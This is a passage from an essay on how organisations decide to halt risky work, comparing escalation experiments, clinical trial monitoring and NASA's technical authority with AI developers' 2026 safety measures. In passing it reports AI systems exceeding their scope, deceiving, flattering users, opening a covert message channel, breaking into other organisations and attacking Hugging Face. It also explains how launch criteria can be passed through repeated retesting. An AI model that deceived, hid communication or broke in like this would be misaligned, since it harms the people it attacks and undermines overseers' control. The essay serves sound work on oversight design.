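Critics disagree about whether regulators would have too much power or too little. Le Pogam says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy the required reports and tests without becoming safer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

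A law with inspections and penalties would change the first game for American companies, because going ahead alone would no longer have a payoff of 4. It would change the game for Chinese companies only if China adopted something similar. Even in the United States, such a law is uncertain, since in September President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

### What does a pause cost?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much a developer loses by pausing. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which takes them away from other work even if some of what they do later proves useful for its products.

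The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November, to $106.45, is weak evidence that investors welcomed its delay. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic had disclosed the pretraining delay in its October prospectus, so attentive investors may already have known about it. The shares had also been trading for only eleven days, and newly listed shares often move sharply. Some buyers may have liked the idea of rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or been reacting to something else.

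It is also impossible to know what the price would have been without the delay. The rise is weak evidence against the claim that investors will punish any developer that slows down, and it doesn't show how much of its lead Anthropic will have lost by January.

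## What makes it easier to stop?

A company that wants its panels to stop when they should can write a rule in advance, bring in somebody new, present the bad figures more plainly, or let an outsider check the decision. Researchers have tested most of these measures in experiments, and medicine and spaceflight have used outside checks for decades. AI developers adopted versions of several measures in 2026, before anyone had much evidence that they work.

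### Rules, newcomers and advice

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw gave students a business decision that had started badly and compared several ways of reducing escalation. Three helped: setting a minimum result in advance, below which the student would change course; making failure less threatening to the person who had made the decision; and judging people on how they reached a decision rather than how it turned out.

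The third would be easy to try at a gate. A pause makes the pump company's chairman look bad if the board judges him only by whether the launch succeeds, but it can count in his favour if the board judges whether he looked for evidence that the alarm was faulty.

In a 1997 study, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested managers with a failing new product. A stopping rule the managers set for themselves helped little. A rule worked out beforehand from the product's figures did better, and so did handing the decision to somebody new. People who want a product to survive can set a lenient rule, or decide later that it was only a rough guide.

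Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports bringing in new decision makers. In a 1997 paper, Staw and two colleagues studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks that changed their senior managers later recognised more of their bad loans. But a newcomer who identifies with their predecessor may still escalate. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in 2009 that people invested more in someone else's failing choice after taking that person's point of view, so replacing a chairman may make little difference if he picks his own successor.

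Behrens and Ernst (2014), in *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, asked 137 research and development managers whether to abandon a project they had chosen, as its losses grew. Visual decision aids and a consultant's advice each made the managers less likely to continue. Combining the two had the strongest effect, and worked better before the product was on sale than afterwards. Both help people read bad news correctly. This fits the earlier finding that people who had merely liked a truck valve misread the news about it as badly as those who had launched it.

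These experiments mostly gave people a failing project and counted how many stopped it. A remedy that also made people stop sound projects would look just as successful, so the results provide little evidence about how often a remedy causes mistaken pauses.

### A rule that kept a product alive

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found that a stopping rule can also make people more likely to continue. In the first experiment, 128 MBA students read a version of the truck valve case. In the story, some had launched the valve themselves, while others had taken over from somebody else. Half read that the valve needed a market share of at least 25%. It won 25.25% in its first year and 23.75% in its second, so under the rule the company should have dropped it.

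Of the 62 people with the rule, 45 (72.6%) kept the valve, compared with 31 of the 61 people (50.8%) without the rule. In a second experiment, the minimum was 10% and the valve's figure was 9.5%.

| Share who kept the valve | Minimum 25%, result 23.75% | No minimum, result 23.75% | Minimum 10%, result 9.5% | No minimum, result 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had launched it | 76.7% | 66.7% | 65% | 60% |
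| People who took over | 68.8% | 35.5% | 56% | 25% |

Bringing in a new decision maker worked well when there was no rule, but most of this advantage disappeared when there was a rule and the valve had only just missed it. The second experiment provides weaker evidence because its overall difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and its percentages fit a sample of 94 people, although 121 should have remained after exclusions.

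Liang argues that the rule becomes a goal in itself, so people stop thinking about the original target and try to reach the minimum, which is closer. Participants with a rule did rate the valve's results as less bad and its goal as easier to reach. But they also learned from the rule that the company would accept 25%, whereas participants without one could only compare 23.75% with a more ambitious forecast. Some of the extra persistence may have been a sensible response to that information.

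Several differences could explain why Simonson and Staw's rule helped and Liang's didn't. Liang tested only near misses, and a rule probably works better when the result is far below the minimum. Unlike an informed rule, Liang's minimum came without the calculation behind it, so participants couldn't tell why 25% was acceptable and 23.75% wasn't. Nobody had to sign anything, so breaking the rule was as easy as keeping it.

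A company can fix the last two problems. It can write down the reason for each readiness criterion and make stopping the default, so that going ahead after a near miss requires a waiver from a named person. Few companies seem to have tried even a simple stopping rule. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using one.

### A committee that sees the results first

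Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, which is probably the best-developed institution for stopping something that its owners want to continue. It usually works like this:

1. Before the trial starts, the sponsor appoints a few doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. None of them should have a financial stake in the drug or treat patients in the trial. A written charter says when they will meet and what would lead them to recommend stopping.
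2. During the trial, a separate statistician prepares the results for each treatment group. The sponsor and the trial's doctors don't see them.
3. At each meeting, the sponsor reports on matters such as recruitment and then leaves. The committee compares the groups in private.
4. The committee recommends continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial. If it recommends continuing, it normally keeps the results to itself.

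The charter often includes a group-sequential boundary, which sets how strong the evidence must be each time the committee looks at the data. A trial needs one because repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a trial will enrol 2,000 patients, half on a drug and half on a placebo, and the committee counts deaths after every 400. Statisticians divide the difference in death rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the drug had no effect, a single comparison would give a ratio beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. If the committee applied 1.96 at all five looks, its chance of a false alarm would be about 14%.

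A boundary that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979 keeps the total at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on.

| Look | Patients in each group | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on the placebo | Ratio | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 28 | 20 | 1.23 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 2.14 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 600 | 96 | 60 | 3.09 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 800 | – | – | – | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.04 |

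This trial reaches the boundary at the third look. Between the second and third looks, 36 people died on the drug and 20 on the placebo, so waiting for stronger evidence may have led to 16 additional deaths. Many trials therefore set a lower bar for harm than for benefit. With a bar of 2 for harm, this trial would have stopped at the second look, but a lower bar also produces more false alarms.

Committees normally treat the boundary as a guide and consider other evidence before advising the sponsor, which makes the final decision. Sponsors usually follow the advice, because a sponsor that refused would have to defend itself to ethics boards and regulators if patients died.

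In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs that doctors were already prescribing to prevent fatal heart rhythms. Fifty-six of the 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. Doctors had reason to believe in the drugs, which did suppress irregular heartbeats. The trial stopped the drugs because the board members, who did not share the doctors' commitment to them, saw the deaths first.

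The case for data monitoring committees rests on experience, because nobody has randomly assigned some trials to have one and others not. These committees can also stop a trial too soon. Bassler and colleagues reported in 2010 that trials stopped early for benefit showed larger effects than similar trials that ran to the end, so some had probably been stopped when chance made the treatment look better than it was.

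An AI developer could, as in clinical trials, keep the people who see the results separate from the people who want the launch. A stopping boundary would be harder to copy, because a released model has no placebo group and the developer may never hear about much of the harm.

### NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted an engineering authority outside the shuttle programme to control the programme's technical requirements. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

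NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and gave named engineers control over particular technical areas. Within about two years, it was running the authority through the engineering departments of its field centres. Engineers there know the hardware better than a separate office would, but they also work for centre directors who want their centres' projects to succeed. Their funding is separate from that of the projects they check, and they can appeal a decision as far as NASA's administrator.

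Before the Discovery launch in 2006, NASA's technical authority ensured that the chief engineer's objection reached the administrator, but it could not stop the launch. In 1986, the engineers who objected to launching Challenger because of its O-rings did not get their objection to the administrator.

It is hard to tell how much safer the technical authority made the shuttle. All 22 flights after Columbia brought their crews home. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two in three chance that the next 22 would all be safe anyway. NASA still had its technical authorities when Starliner launched, yet the investigation of Starliner described managers who ignored dissent.

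### Four remedies in AI development

The AI developers' newer remedies address different failures, so a company that adopts one of them may still need the others.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Who could override it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training continues | People treat missing evidence as permission to go ahead | The senior leaders who approve it | Long use in other industries, with some bad failures |
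| Embedded evaluators | Bad news stays inside the company | The company, which can ignore their findings | Early reviews of one company |
| Launch-blocking criteria | A panel explains away a bad result | The company's leaders | Mixed experiments and a few withheld models |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model speeds up research before anyone has studied it | Anthropic | None yet |

OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases put the burden of proof on the people who want a training run to continue. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should also have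 a plan ready to pause every run that relies on a safety case if a new problem undermines it.

Requiring someone to object protects that person, because objecting is her job. Her objection may be less persuasive for the same reason. Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more carefully after hearing a real dissenter than after hearing someone who had been told to dissent.

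The vetoes are a real improvement on a system in which one executive decides, but everyone who holds one is a senior employee of the same company. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on the blog thezvi, that the board and ordinary technical staff should have vetoes too. He also worries that a safety case built from a list of known risks will miss unknown ones. He wants OpenAI to count blocked attempts at misbehaviour as incidents, which would guard against treating near misses as successes.

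The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI says only that, for safety reviews at later stages, its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. But OpenAI can't easily abolish that oversight. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made the role of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure.

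Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases, but a carelessly written one can miss a fatal danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

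OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts has a better chance of working than most rules in the experiments, because it makes stopping the default and doesn't depend on a market-share target that a project could narrowly miss. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise each alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Adding the rule's 30 minutes, agents could misbehave for about an hour before anyone stops them. That is short compared with the three days of the Hugging Face attack, but a program can copy secrets in seconds.

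### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In October Anthropic gave six employees of the non-profit METR office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

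Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

This arrangement mainly addresses failures to pass information from engineers to top executives. An evaluator who can read the incident reports doesn't depend on a manager's summary, and if managers don't listen, she can reach the public if she is allowed to publish. The bank study gives some support, since closer monitoring reduced escalation there. The messenger experiments suggest that managers will listen more to an evaluator they see as a partner, though one who wants to stay welcome may soften her findings.

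Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. It is weakest on power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic chose METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

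METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress shows that METR can publish something important. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator says a model isn't ready but the company wants to release it.

### Criteria that block a launch

After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI said that bad behaviour, and even testers' impressions, could block a launch. The best evidence that such criteria affect launch decisions is the company's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model exceeded its scope and was more deceptive than its predecessor. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible test because nobody has to agree first on how much deception is acceptable, but it would let through a model as deceptive as the last one.

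Numerical criteria are easier to game. Suppose a model may exceed its instructions in at most 5% of 300 test tasks, and its true rate is 6%. It has about a 28% chance of passing by luck. If the team keeps making small changes that have no effect and retesting, up to four tests in all, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 73%. This can happen without anyone cheating. Clinical trials have the same problem when a committee looks at the data five times, and the remedy is similar. The team can fix the number of attempts in advance or require a better score on each new attempt.

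If the experiments on self-made rules apply to companies, an outsider should write the criteria. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a shared standards body by early 2027. That body could write the criteria if it has its own staff, but if the companies write its standards, the criteria will still be self-made.

### Fourteen days

Anthropic's newest remedy is to wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. Amodei says even this is long enough to stop a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that the wait may get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

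The wait is a delay in the sense used for the pump, because the research can begin on day 15 whatever anyone has found. It would become a pause if Anthropic said which tests it would run in those two weeks and what result would extend the wait. Two weeks is also short. Some of Claude's break-ins at other organisations went unnoticed for months, and OpenAI's agents used their improvised message channel about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

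Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts safety work and decides for itself what qualifies. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or capabilities work, since it makes the model both safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators could check how Anthropic classifies such projects, if they see the project list. Amodei describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, so for now Anthropic can drop the wait at any time.

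There is better evidence that waiting can help if people use the time. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its longer training delay. We can't tell from that figure how many were serious, or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

### Would an AI adviser do better?

An AI system might seem an ideal adviser at a gate because it has no career to protect and didn't spend the $8 million. OpenAI already uses something similar in its monitoring, where classifiers send suspicious activity to automated investigators before a person sees it.

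*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether a language model escalates commitment. Its four studies ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025.

The first study repeated Staw's experiment. When the model had chosen a division that then failed, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million, compared with about $13 million from Staw's students. The model gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when someone else had made the first choice, which is the reverse of what self-justification predicts.

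In the second study, the model advised a vice-president, and in 500 trials it never backed a plan to put more money into a failing division. But it backed more money for a successful division only 5.6% of the time, so the result may not show that it resists escalation. The model may have tended to disagree with any plan, or the researchers' measure may be flawed.

In the third study, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports average allocations of 0.462 and 0.992 for the two groups and 0.487 overall, but two groups of almost equal size should average about 0.73. If the figures were reliable, they would be a good reason not to let a committee of AI agents decide.

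The fourth study combined several pressures. The model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. His share options depended on that division, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. In 97.45% of 2,000 trials, the model allocated at least 60% of a $50 million budget to the failing division, and its average allocation was 69%.

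Barkett and colleagues read this as escalation under pressure, but the study had no comparison group without the pressures, and a model told to play a man under such pressure may just be playing him well. His options also gave him a selfish reason to fund the division that had nothing to do with past spending. The study does show that the model's advice depended heavily on the story it was told. A project manager who writes that story for an AI adviser therefore has as much influence as one who writes the panel's slides.

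Developers had much more capable models by late 2026, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the four studies using them. A company that wants an AI adviser could run its own inexpensive check by giving the model the same test results twice, once with the project's history and once without, to see whether the advice changes. Someone on the panel would still have to take the model's advice seriously for it to affect the decision.

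### What the remedies cost

Every remedy that makes stopping easier will cause some mistaken pauses, as a stricter panel would. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases, and some of the delayed models would presumably have done no harm.

Extra reviewers can also make a gate worse. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of faulty releases and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones. The company replaces her with three reviewers, each with a veto. Each still wrongly stops 10% of sound releases but catches only 40% of faulty ones, because each checks less carefully when two colleagues are also checking. If their errors are independent, together they catch 78% of faulty releases, slightly fewer than she did alone, and wrongly stop 27% of sound ones. They may catch even fewer, because people who read the same safety case often miss the same faults.

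Accountability can go wrong too. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants to hold a senior leader directly responsible for each safety case and any incident response, and to include this in performance reviews. If reviewers judge whether the safety case was honest and thorough, this resembles the process-based judgement that worked in Simonson and Staw's study. If they count incidents instead, the leader has a reason to label incidents as something else, just as the bank's lenders avoided downgrading their own borrowers.
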